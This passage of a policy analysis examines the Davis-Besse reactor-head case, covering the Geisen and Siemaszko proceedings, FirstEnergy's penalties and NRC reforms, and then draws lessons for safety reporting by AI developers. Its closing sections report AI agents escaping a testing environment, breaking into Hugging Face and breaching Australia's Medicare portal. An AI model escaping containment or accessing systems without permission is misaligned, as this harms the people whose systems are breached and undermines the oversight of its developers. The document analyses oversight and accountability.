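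Geisen asked for a hearing on 23 February 2006, according to NRC's *In the Matter of David Geisen* (2006), and the agency appointed a licensing board of three administrative judges. The NRC staff wanted to delay the hearing until the criminal case was over, but the board refused, and the commissioners upheld that decision in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2006). The criminal trial finished first anyway. The staff then argued that Geisen could not dispute again what the conviction had settled.

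In December 2008 the board asked the staff further questions about this argument and due process, according to NRC (2009). A majority decided that the verdict did not bind the board, which judged the evidence itself after a five-day hearing. Geisen had already agreed in writing that certain statements were false, so the hearing was again mainly about what he knew.

In August 2009, judges Michael Farrar and Nicholas Trikouros set the ban aside in decision LBP-09-24. The staff only had to show that Geisen more likely than not knew the statements were false, and the majority found that the staff had not. The third judge, Roy Hawkens, dissented. He thought Geisen must have known, given the documents Geisen admitted he had read, discussed or approved.

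The NRC's commissioners affirmed the board's decision in CLI-10-23 on 27 August 2010, six weeks after the Sixth Circuit had upheld the convictions. The board later quoted their reasoning in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2011). The commissioners had "no doubt" that the board could have inferred that Geisen knowingly misled the agency, but they would not overturn the majority's findings, whether or not they would have made the same ones.

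The victory had limited practical benefit for Geisen. The ban had already lasted almost three years and eight months when the board lifted it. His sentence also barred him from working for any NRC licensee during his three years of probation. If the probation began at his sentencing on 1 May 2008, it would have barred him until May 2011, four months after the original ban was due to end.

Board members were also uneasy about how the staff had imposed the ban. The agency's investigators had finished their report in August 2003, but the January 2006 order took effect immediately, before any hearing. Even Hawkens, who would have upheld the charge, noted that the staff had had ample time to arrange one.

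Geisen applied for more than $250,000 in legal costs. The three judges unanimously refused in March 2011, holding that the law on recovering costs did not cover his hearing and that the staff had been reasonable in bringing its case.

### Why the jury and the licensing board disagreed

The disagreement is more puzzling because the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt and the board did not. One explanation is that they applied different tests of knowledge. The jury could convict if Geisen had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but according to O'Toole and colleagues, the board rejected that theory and required actual knowledge. A manager who thought the 1996 figure was very probably wrong, and deliberately avoided asking Goyal about it, could be guilty under the first test and cleared under the second.

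Geisen's lawyers claimed that the jury had convicted him only because of the instruction. They could not have known this, and the jury and the board also differed over the facts. Prosecutors had relied heavily on Martin's evidence that Geisen watched the tapes in August 2001. The board's majority considered Martin honest but gave his record of the interview no weight, because it was "irrefutably inconsistent" with the other evidence about what Geisen did that month. Without that record, the case that Geisen knew about the 1996 tape is much weaker.

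The Sixth Circuit deferred to the jury and the commissioners deferred to the board, so neither decided whether the result it upheld was the better reading of the evidence. The lawyers overstated the NRC's decision when they said it had found that Geisen had no actual knowledge. The majority found that the staff had failed to prove actual knowledge, and it described the staff's evidence as abundant.

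Based on the documents, Geisen very likely knew that deposits had obstructed the 2000 inspection. It remains unclear whether he knew the truth about the 1996 inspection, but by his own account he vouched for it without speaking to the engineer who had carried it out.

### Siemaszko and the whistleblower claim

FirstEnergy fired Siemaszko in September 2002 for his part in giving the NRC inaccurate information. He filed a whistleblower complaint, and his supporters said the company was punishing an engineer who had raised safety concerns. They had some grounds for this. He had placed the hold on the head in 2000, and in August 2001 he was still asking for larger openings. In his first draft of the answer to the NRC, he acknowledged that the size of the existing openings had limited the cleaning, but the final letter does not seem to have included this.

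The same draft contained the claim that the plant had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles. Siemaszko then produced the table of nozzles, which the Justice Department said included false information about 1996 and about visual inspections that did not appear on any tape. He had also told the NRC in person that he was "at peace in his soul" about the results from 2000.

A Labor Department investigator testified at Siemaszko's trial that the department had investigated and dismissed his whistleblower complaint. The investigator said Siemaszko had admitted during that inquiry that he lied to the NRC and that FirstEnergy fired him for it. This account comes from the prosecutors' announcement of the conviction, but it describes sworn testimony that his lawyers could challenge.

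Siemaszko tried to get the head cleaned in 2000, and a year later he helped to tell the NRC that the inspection had been adequate. His earlier effort makes the later statements harder to excuse as ignorance, because few people at the plant understood better why a dirty head could not be inspected properly. But it counts in his favour when his responsibility is compared with that of the manager who lifted the hold.

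### The managers who did not stand trial

One complaint about the prosecutions is that more senior people escaped charges. Geisen, a middle manager, was the highest-ranking person to face a jury. Moffitt, his supervisor, told the court that he had been a target of the investigation. After he met prosecutors in 2005, they downgraded him from target to subject, and he later testified for the government. Guy Campbell, the vice president in charge of the plant, was to swear to the first letter. He was not among the three people indicted or the four witnesses whose negotiations with prosecutors came up at trial.

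The complaint has some merit. The Sixth Circuit treated pressure from Geisen's superiors as evidence that he intended to deceive the NRC, yet none of those superiors faced a jury trial over the letters. Prosecutors also commonly use a subordinate's testimony to build a case against a superior, but here a director testified against the manager below him.

Section 1001 requires knowledge, so wanting to keep a plant running was not enough for a conviction. A vice president who swore to a letter after a page of engineers had signed for it had a stronger version of Geisen's defence, since he was further from the tapes and had more signatures to rely on. The review system that failed to catch the errors would therefore also have made him difficult to convict. The government had been willing to spare Geisen as well, so his trial does not show that prosecutors had singled him out as the worst offender.

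FirstEnergy fired Siemaszko and Goyal, although Goyal had repeatedly questioned the inflated figures before signing the green sheet. By contrast, Lew Myers, the chief operating officer, wrote to Geisen that his performance had fallen below expectations but that he had not engaged in deliberate misconduct. The company would therefore pay for his lawyers, unless it later decided otherwise. The licensing board gave the letter's date as 24 February 2002, which must be a mistake, because nobody found the cavity until March.

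## What the company paid and what the NRC changed

FirstEnergy paid two penalties over Davis-Besse, each a record for the US nuclear industry at the time. The NRC fined it $5.45 million in April 2005, and in January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. No court convicted FirstEnergy, but it admitted that its letters to the NRC contained false statements. The NRC began requiring the kind of inspection that FirstEnergy had postponed at every plant at risk. In 2026, the agency approved inspection cuts that kept this requirement but reduced much of its other oversight.

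### Where the money went

The $5.45 million was a civil penalty. In its 2014 digest, the NRC said it imposed the penalty for the plant's poor performance, including its failure to carry out its boric acid and corrective action programmes properly. The digest does not list a separate amount for each violation.

FirstEnergy agreed to pay the $28 million in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice. The company could not deduct any of it from its taxes or try to recover it through customers' electricity rates. A letter attached to the agreement set out how to divide the money.

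| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Penalty | $23,650,000 |
| Ottawa National Wildlife Refuge | Wetlands ($800,000) and a visitor centre ($550,000) | $1,350,000 |
| Cuyahoga Valley National Park | Extending a trail in Cleveland | $1,000,000 |
| Habitat for Humanity | Energy-efficient homes in northern Ohio | $1,000,000 |
| University of Toledo | Energy research and training for engineering students | $500,000 |
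| Ottawa County's emergency agency | Communications equipment | $500,000 |

Whenever FirstEnergy publicised one of these projects, it had to disclose that the money came from a deal with prosecutors.

### What FirstEnergy admitted

The main admission is narrower than a guilty plea. FirstEnergy admitted that the Justice Department "can prove" that its employees "knowingly made false representations" to the NRC between 3 September and 28 November 2001. In an attached statement of facts, it admitted outright that four claims in its letters were false:

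- on 4 September, that staff inspected the head in accordance with the plant's boric acid procedure;
- on 17 October, that they had inspected the entire head in 1996;
- on 30 October, that they had cleaned the head in 2000 to allow a good inspection of the bare metal in 2002;
- on 1 November, that the entire head had been visible in 1996 and that staff had inspected every nozzle except the four at the centre.

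None of the four comes from the letter with the photographs, although the Sixth Circuit later thought the count based on that letter was probably the strongest against Geisen.

According to the statement of facts, the engineer who carried out the 1996 inspection assured the author of the November risk assessment that its assumption about that inspection was correct. That engineer was Goyal, who later testified that he had told Siemaszko the inspection had not covered every nozzle. He may have said both things to different people, but he objected less consistently than his emails of August 2001 suggest.

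Prosecutors agreed not to seek an indictment in return for the company's admissions, payment and cooperation. If FirstEnergy materially broke the agreement, prosecutors could charge it without going to a grand jury and use the statement of facts as evidence. The company had 48 hours to repudiate any contrary statement by its lawyers or staff after the Justice Department notified it of one. These terms ran until 31 December 2006, less than a year after the deal.

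Exponent's report, which concluded that the cavity had formed late and quickly, reached FirstEnergy's insurer 13 days before the agreement expired. FirstEnergy had promised to give the Justice Department and the NRC any documents that might be relevant to further investigations of the false statements. That promise may not have covered the report, because Exponent had studied when the acid dissolved the steel rather than what the letters claimed. The NRC did not hear about the report until February.

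### Whether the penalties could deter

David Uhlmann, head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, said the $28 million penalty would show the operators of all 104 US reactors that the government would deal harshly with lying. Dennis Kucinich, a Cleveland congressman who wanted the NRC to revoke the plant's licence, called it a slap on the wrist. He said it was less than 1 percent of the parent company's 2004 profit, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying*, but it was about 3 percent of the roughly $880 million the company earned that year. The two penalties together equalled 5.5 percent of the cost of the shutdown, which the Blade put at $605 million.

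These percentages give a sense of scale but are a poor test of deterrence, which depends on how much the company stood to gain by misleading the NRC and how likely it was to get caught. The cost of the shutdown measures neither, because an honest inspection would also have led to a long outage.

The penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy made by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection, according to an official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). That is plausible. The plant ran for 47 days after the NRC's deadline, and the parent company later paid $0.38 million to $0.58 million a day to replace its power:

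47 days × $0.38 million to $0.58 million a day = $18 million to $27 million.

On this measure, the $28 million took back the gain and added little punishment. Even if FirstEnergy had known that getting caught would cost it $33.45 million in total, it would still have expected to profit from lying unless it put its chance of getting caught above 54 percent (18 ÷ 33.45), or above 81 percent at the higher power price.

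But revenue overstates the gain, because the plant had to shut down for refuelling anyway. Plant staff estimated that a combined inspection and refuelling outage starting in January 2002 would last 45 days, compared with 34 days for the outage planned for the end of March. At the same prices, the 11 extra days would have cost $4 million to $6 million. The true figure was probably higher, since power cost more in January and the plant would have discarded usable fuel. If the gain was only $4 million to $6 million, a chance of detection between one in eight and one in five would have been enough to make lying unprofitable.

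Nobody knows what chance FirstEnergy's managers would have given of the false statements being discovered, but they had reasons to think it was low. The company held the inspection tapes, and its letters had passed an internal review. If the February inspection had found only a few cracked nozzles, as at similar plants, the NRC would have had little reason to compare old tapes with old letters. But Geisen had shown parts of the tapes to the agency's staff, and anyone who looked at the head in February would see the deposits. Criminal investigators became involved only because of the cavity, which managers who believed the head was sound could not have expected.

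The fines were a weak deterrent if the company gained close to $28 million, and perhaps an adequate one if it gained closer to $5 million. Prosecuting individuals may have worried managers at other plants more than the fines did, because shareholders pay a company's fine.

Uhlmann said prosecutors also deferred the case because they had concluded that FirstEnergy's corporate culture was very different from four years earlier. FirstEnergy had different senior managers by then, and a spokesman called it "a new company".

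### The conditions for restart

The NRC had kept Davis-Besse shut under a special procedure for plants with serious performance problems. FirstEnergy had to meet the criteria set under that procedure before it could restart the plant. The company installed an unused reactor head from a cancelled plant in Midland, Michigan, repaired the sump and pumps, and brought in new management.

Safety culture, the priority an organisation and its staff give to safety, was one of the last issues to settle. GAO reported that in a company survey in November 2003, about 17 percent of employees and contractors thought management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems. The next month the NRC found significant improvement but was not sure it would last.

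The restart order required FirstEnergy to hire an outside organisation to assess the plant's operations every year for five years. (The NRC's digest dates the order to February 2004, but GAO and the Blade put the restart approval in March.) The assessors gave the NRC a source of information besides the company's managers, though not a fully independent one, since the company hired them. In 2009 the NRC agreed that FirstEnergy had met all the conditions, and the order lapsed.

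### New rules for every plant

In February 2003 the NRC ordered operators of all plants with susceptible heads to examine the head's surface for leaks and boric acid. They also had to test the nozzles with methods that could find cracks before they leaked. The NRC then worked with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to make these requirements permanent and added them to its regulations.

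Under the new rules, operators could no longer avoid a new inspection by describing an old one favourably. They still carried out the inspections and reported the results themselves, so the NRC still depended on their honesty, but about a much narrower matter.

The agency's task force had made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Several of the resulting changes dealt with failures that had let the corrosion continue:

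- A central office now screens reports of problems at US and foreign plants every day and passes on the lessons. The NRC had closed an earlier office with about 33 staff in 1999, though GAO noted that it had not flagged boric acid corrosion either.
- Every three years the NRC audits how operators keep track of their commitments to it, checking a sample. It also looks harder at problems that plants leave unresolved for years, as Davis-Besse did with the access openings.
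- Inspectors receive training on boric acid corrosion and on keeping a questioning attitude.
- The NRC monitors gaps in resident inspector posts and aims to keep at least 90 percent of them covered.

The managers rejected the other two recommendations because they said existing procedures already did what was being recommended. One was to review how the industry weighs economic factors when it decides on repairs, and to consider this in new guidance on testing nozzles. The other was to revise the criteria for reviewing industry reports that nobody had formally submitted to the NRC. The existing procedures had not stopped Davis-Besse from putting off its access openings, or kept EPRI's corrosion data from being neglected.

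The NRC was short of the staff time needed to carry out the recommendations it had accepted. GAO reported that the new work on reactor heads and corrective action programmes would take at least 200 more inspection hours per reactor each year, after total inspection hours had fallen by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. The NRC also indefinitely postponed a study of how to calculate the risk from parts such as the reactor head, a risk its 2001 estimate had left out.

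Nobody at the NRC faced discipline. Martin Virgilio, a deputy executive director at the agency, told reporters that discipline was unnecessary because FirstEnergy had not been forthright. The company's lack of candor may excuse some of the NRC's decisions in late 2001, but it does not explain why the agency failed to follow up on the leakage and rust that its own inspectors had reported in 1999.

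### The GAO advice that the NRC refused

GAO made five recommendations in 2004, and the NRC disagreed with two. One of the two called for specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including which factors to consider, how much weight to give them and how good the evidence had to be. The NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient in the vast majority of situations, and that its most senior managers decided the rare unclear cases after consulting experts. It had decided the Davis-Besse case in much the same way. The NRC's reactor office later adopted an internal procedure, LIC-504, for using risk estimates in decisions about newly discovered problems, which covers some of what GAO had asked for.

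GAO also wanted the NRC to have a method for assessing operators' safety culture, so that it would notice a decline before equipment was damaged. The NRC objected that such judgements were subjective and that getting involved in an operator's organisation would amount to managing it. GAO answered that it was asking the NRC to monitor safety culture, not to prescribe how companies organised themselves, and that Canada, Finland, the United Kingdom and others already assessed it. The NRC's objection was also hard to reconcile with the series of safety culture inspections it carried out at Davis-Besse before the restart.

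The NRC later moved towards GAO's position on safety culture. By 2014 it had concluded that a weak safety culture was one of the root causes of the corrosion, and had changed its inspections and performance assessments to make such weaknesses easier to detect.

### The test of 2010

Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling on 28 February 2010, about six years after the restart. Staff examined every nozzle on the replacement head by camera and ultrasound, as the rules now required, and found flaws in 24 of the 69, compared with five in 2002. There was only a little boric acid on the head, and it had not weakened the steel.

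The cracks had appeared unusually quickly. The NRC attributed this largely to the head running slightly hotter than expected, and thought that the metal's poor internal structure had probably contributed. The nozzles were made of Alloy 600, like the old ones, so the replacement head had the same weakness as the original. A special inspection team concluded that FirstEnergy had met the NRC's requirements and that the head was fit to return to service. The agency still made the company replace it again in 2011.

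According to the NRC's digest, the cracking could have led to a situation like the one in 2002 if staff had not looked for it. Its discovery is the best evidence that the new inspection rule works, because staff found far more flawed nozzles than in 2002 and caught them before any serious corrosion. It is much weaker evidence of FirstEnergy's honesty, since the company had no old record to defend and was not seeking an extension.

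### The bribery case and the plant's new owner

The parent company signed a deferred prosecution agreement in July 2021 over bribes connected with its nuclear plants. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio announced a $230 million penalty, about eight times the 2006 sum (*FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*). Half went to the federal government and half to an Ohio programme that helps people pay their utility bills.

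The parent company admitted paying millions of dollars to an elected state official, through a non-profit organisation, in return for his work on nuclear legislation. It had also paid $4.3 million to a second official. The law, House Bill 6 of 2019, provided subsidies for Davis-Besse and Perry, Ohio's other nuclear plant. The state repealed the subsidies in 2021. Prosecutors had filed no charge in 2006, but this time they charged the company with conspiracy to commit honest services wire fraud. The company could get the charge dismissed by keeping to the agreement.

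The bribery is poor evidence of how Davis-Besse's staff reported to the NRC after 2002, because it was a different offence and involved executives at the parent company. But the 2006 deal did not stop the wider company from deceiving the public about its nuclear plants, since executives used non-profit organisations to hide the source of the payments.

By 2021 the parent company no longer owned Davis-Besse. Its power-generating subsidiary had gone bankrupt in 2018 and emerged in 2020 as an independent company, Energy Harbor, which kept the plant. Vistra, a Texas power company, bought Energy Harbor in March 2024 and now owns the plant.

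### Whether the safeguards still stand

The NRC kept the requirement to examine the head and nozzles when it changed its inspection programme in 2026, but other safeguards are now weaker. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had told the agency to make its oversight more efficient. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

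In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the NRC's staff proposed most of the cuts. The commissioners approved them on 25 March with some changes, which Tomas Herrera, the agency's acting secretary, set out in a memorandum.

| Part of the programme | Before | As approved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection at a site with two reactors | 2,018 hours a year | 1,245 hours a year in the staff's proposal |
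| Team inspection of how a plant finds and corrects its problems | Every two years | Every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope |
| Engineering inspections | 280 hours a year on average | 175 hours every three years |
| Resident inspectors | At least two per site | No change |

Inspectors will also spend fewer hours reviewing how plants control boric acid corrosion. The deepest cut is to engineering inspections, from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the overall reduction as 38 percent, including savings made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections.

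King justified the cuts by citing 25 years of improvement, in which the number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent and emergency shutdowns roughly halved. In ANS's *NRC adopts ROP updates*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the changes "right-size our oversight program". The safety trends are good evidence about the industry as a whole, but they can't be used to predict which plant will be an exception, as Davis-Besse was when it had only green grades while acid was dissolving its reactor head.

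Commissioner Bradley Crowell made a similar point when he voted on the proposal. A footnote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* cites Davis-Besse as proof that individual operators can run into trouble even in a mature industry. Crowell approved most of the cuts but objected to the staff's plan to abolish the team inspection of corrective action programmes, and the Commission kept it in reduced form. He also wanted engineering inspections to stay annual until the NRC had reviewed how well the new version worked, but the Commission did not agree.

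The new threshold for recording problems may matter more than the hours. Inspectors will generally record a problem in their public reports only if it has had an actual effect, such as putting safety equipment out of action. If a safety margin has shrunk but the equipment still works, the problem counts as minor, and the operator deals with it through its own records. King expects this to make inspectors' judgements more consistent. But another new threshold, in 2000, was one reason inspection reports on Davis-Besse stopped mentioning leakage, boric acid and rust. King also lists as possible drawbacks that inspectors may miss hidden problems and take longer to spot early signs of decline.

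The Commission had already decided in January 2026 that several White findings, one step worse than green, would no longer combine to move a plant to the next level of oversight. Carrie Safford, then the NRC's secretary, recorded the decision. The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2025) deals with safety culture together with "cross-cutting areas", which are broad causes of findings, such as human performance. Inspectors used to identify a specific weakness within an area but will now name only the area, which will make a pattern like the one at Davis-Besse harder to see.

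The head inspection requirement is in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which the agency is rewriting under the executive order. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight rules that would apply to both existing and new plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

A week later Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its changes on safety. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and asked what decline in performance would make the agency restore a requirement it had removed. The commissioners have told staff that they may tighten inspections again if safety declines significantly. The staff aim to finish their first review of the new programme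 in December 2028.

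## What the case suggests for safety reporting by AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI models now write safety reports in conditions that partly resemble FirstEnergy's in 2001, because they hold most of the evidence and have schedules they want to keep. Writers on AI policy often borrow from nuclear power. Three of OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and researchers have adapted the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe, partly from the nuclear industry. The comparison with Davis-Besse below does not come from these sources and is narrower, since it concerns only the accuracy of what a company reports about its own checks.

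Nobody has shown that any of the AI episodes below was a crime like those at Davis-Besse.

### Laws on false safety statements

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, prohibits developers of the largest AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. These developers must also publish reports on new models. The biggest developers must publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they are following it.

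SB 53 is more forgiving than the NRC's rule on accuracy. The utility at North Anna paid a fine for statements it had believed, but SB 53 exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company whose manager vouched for a colleague's figure without checking it, as Geisen did, could at least argue that it qualified for this exemption, but it would have no such argument under the NRC's rule.

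New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers incomplete answers as well as false ones, and a developer can break the rule through negligence.

| Law, as enacted | Statements covered | Maximum penalty | Power to check the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million a violation | No required audit; the attorney general can investigate |
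| RAISE Act (New York) | False statements and missing reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A new state office oversees developers |
| AI Act (European Union) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to the European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself |
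| Section 1001 (US federal) | Knowing and wilful false statements in federal matters | Five years in prison | Prosecutors can obtain records through a grand jury |

Section 1001, the law under which Geisen and Siemaszko were convicted, would apply to an AI developer that knowingly lied to a federal agency, even if it had volunteered the information. It would also cover lies to a congressional committee during an investigation, but not normally false statements in a blog post, a report to a private evaluator or a letter to a foreign parliament. Concealment is harder to prosecute than a false statement, because courts generally treat it as a crime only when there was a legal duty to disclose. FirstEnergy had that duty under its licence, but an AI developer often has no equivalent.

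Older laws fill some of the gap. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable to investors for a material misstatement in its registration papers, even if it did not mean to mislead them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

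Only the European law in the table explicitly gives a regulator the power to test a developer's model. In the United States, the closest thing to an inspection of a developer's claims has come from outside evaluators, who work on terms they and the company have agreed on.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks its models pose and has let outsiders review parts of them. One reviewer is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed that the risk was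 very low, but mainly because of newer evidence, including its own tests.

FirstEnergy made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it wrote "flange leak evident" for nozzles that nobody could see. METR saw Anthropic's error, published it and expected the company to correct the public report, but the NRC's staff did not discover FirstEnergy's error until after the cavity was found.

The August report is a harder case. Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The factor of two mattered because it is part of a threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed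 much to the research, and it is plausible that AI is the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

METR could read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less definite than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

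In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

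The August wording did not contradict Anthropic's central estimate, which was just below two, and FirstEnergy's phrase "some accumulation" of boric acid was not strictly false. But both companies left out detail that readers needed. The omission at Davis-Besse was far worse, because FirstEnergy never sent the NRC the internal records that described the hardened deposits, whereas Anthropic gave its reviewer the document that revealed the difference.

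### What METR saw and could not publish

METR also did its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic. Its staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

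Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

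The redactions have since led to a dispute with a committee of the British House of Commons. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day that a reason not to publish something did not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for the report by 11 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has backed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

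Byrne's argument is stronger. NRC inspectors could read condition reports that the public never saw, and this did not expose the plants' commercial secrets. But a parliamentary committee lacks technical staff comparable to the NRC's and might learn little from the material without METR's help.

Evaluators often have much less to work with. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also written for METR, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. But reviewers who have only a company's report can test only the reasoning in it. The NRC's staff were in much the same position when they had FirstEnergy's photographs but not the tapes.

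### OpenAI's dismissals and the Medicare breach

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired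 all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who leaks secrets. But whichever account is right, employees who have to answer an evaluator's questions may now be more guarded, as the researchers said they feared. At Davis-Besse, the NRC did not learn in 2001 that Goyal had disputed the figures.

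In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to a November report in Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Four advocacy groups cite the breach in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against five AI companies.

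Three months of silence does not by itself show that OpenAI was hiding something, because the company may not have known in June. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents for weeks. The NRC's rule requiring licensees to volunteer information had the same weakness, because it covered only information that the licensee had itself identified as significant.

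California's SB 53 would probably not have helped Australia. It gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but it defines such incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic harm. In September, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked four companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including circumvented safeguards (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

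### Delays that the companies chose

Both companies have also delayed work on models without a regulator ordering it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

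These decisions are evidence against the claim that AI companies always put the schedule first. OpenAI's decision is stronger evidence because it gave up a planned release over an unfavourable test result, which FirstEnergy never did. Anthropic may have given up less, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that its delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Neither decision is much evidence that the companies' reports are accurate or inaccurate, because a developer that holds back a model, like a reactor operator that shut down on time in 2001, has little reason to defend its records.

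### Count what nobody examined

FirstEnergy told the NRC that its staff had viewed 45 of the 69 nozzles in 2000 and never defined "viewed". A reporting rule could require every claim of coverage to give the total, the test for counting something as examined, and the number left over. By the NRC inspector's later count, FirstEnergy's entry for 2000 would have been:

- 5 nozzles open to a qualified visual examination;
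- 18 visible, but not well enough;
- 46 not visible.

If the plant's reports had stated which parts of the reactor head were not inspected, reviewers could not have mistaken them for reports of a full inspection. An AI developer would report in the same way on its staff surveys, its tests for dangerous abilities and its monitoring of agents. It would record missing survey answers as missing. If it had checked only a tenth of its agents' activity, it would have to disclose that it had not checked the rest.

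The rule is easy to follow only where the company has already kept track of the numbers. Publishing the figures could also help attackers by showing them where monitoring is thin, so some might have to go to a regulator in confidence. The larger problem is that nobody can list all the ways a model might misbehave, whereas the Davis-Besse reactor head had a known total of 69 nozzles. A developer could truthfully report that it had completed every planned test and still have left out an important one.

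### Let the evaluator choose the sample

Geisen chose which photographs the NRC received and which stretches of tape its staff watched. The remedy is for the company to hand over a complete index of its evidence and let the evaluator pick. Suppose the NRC's reviewer had picked three nozzles at random and asked to see each of them on the 2000 tape. The chance that all three were visible was

23/69 × 22/68 × 21/67 = 0.034, or about 3 percent.

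With five nozzles it would have been 0.3 percent. A request that took a few minutes would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

Random samples work this well only when the problem is common. If a model did something dangerous in one of every 10,000 test runs, an evaluator would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example. An AI could read them, but the evaluator would then depend on it to recognise the behaviour.

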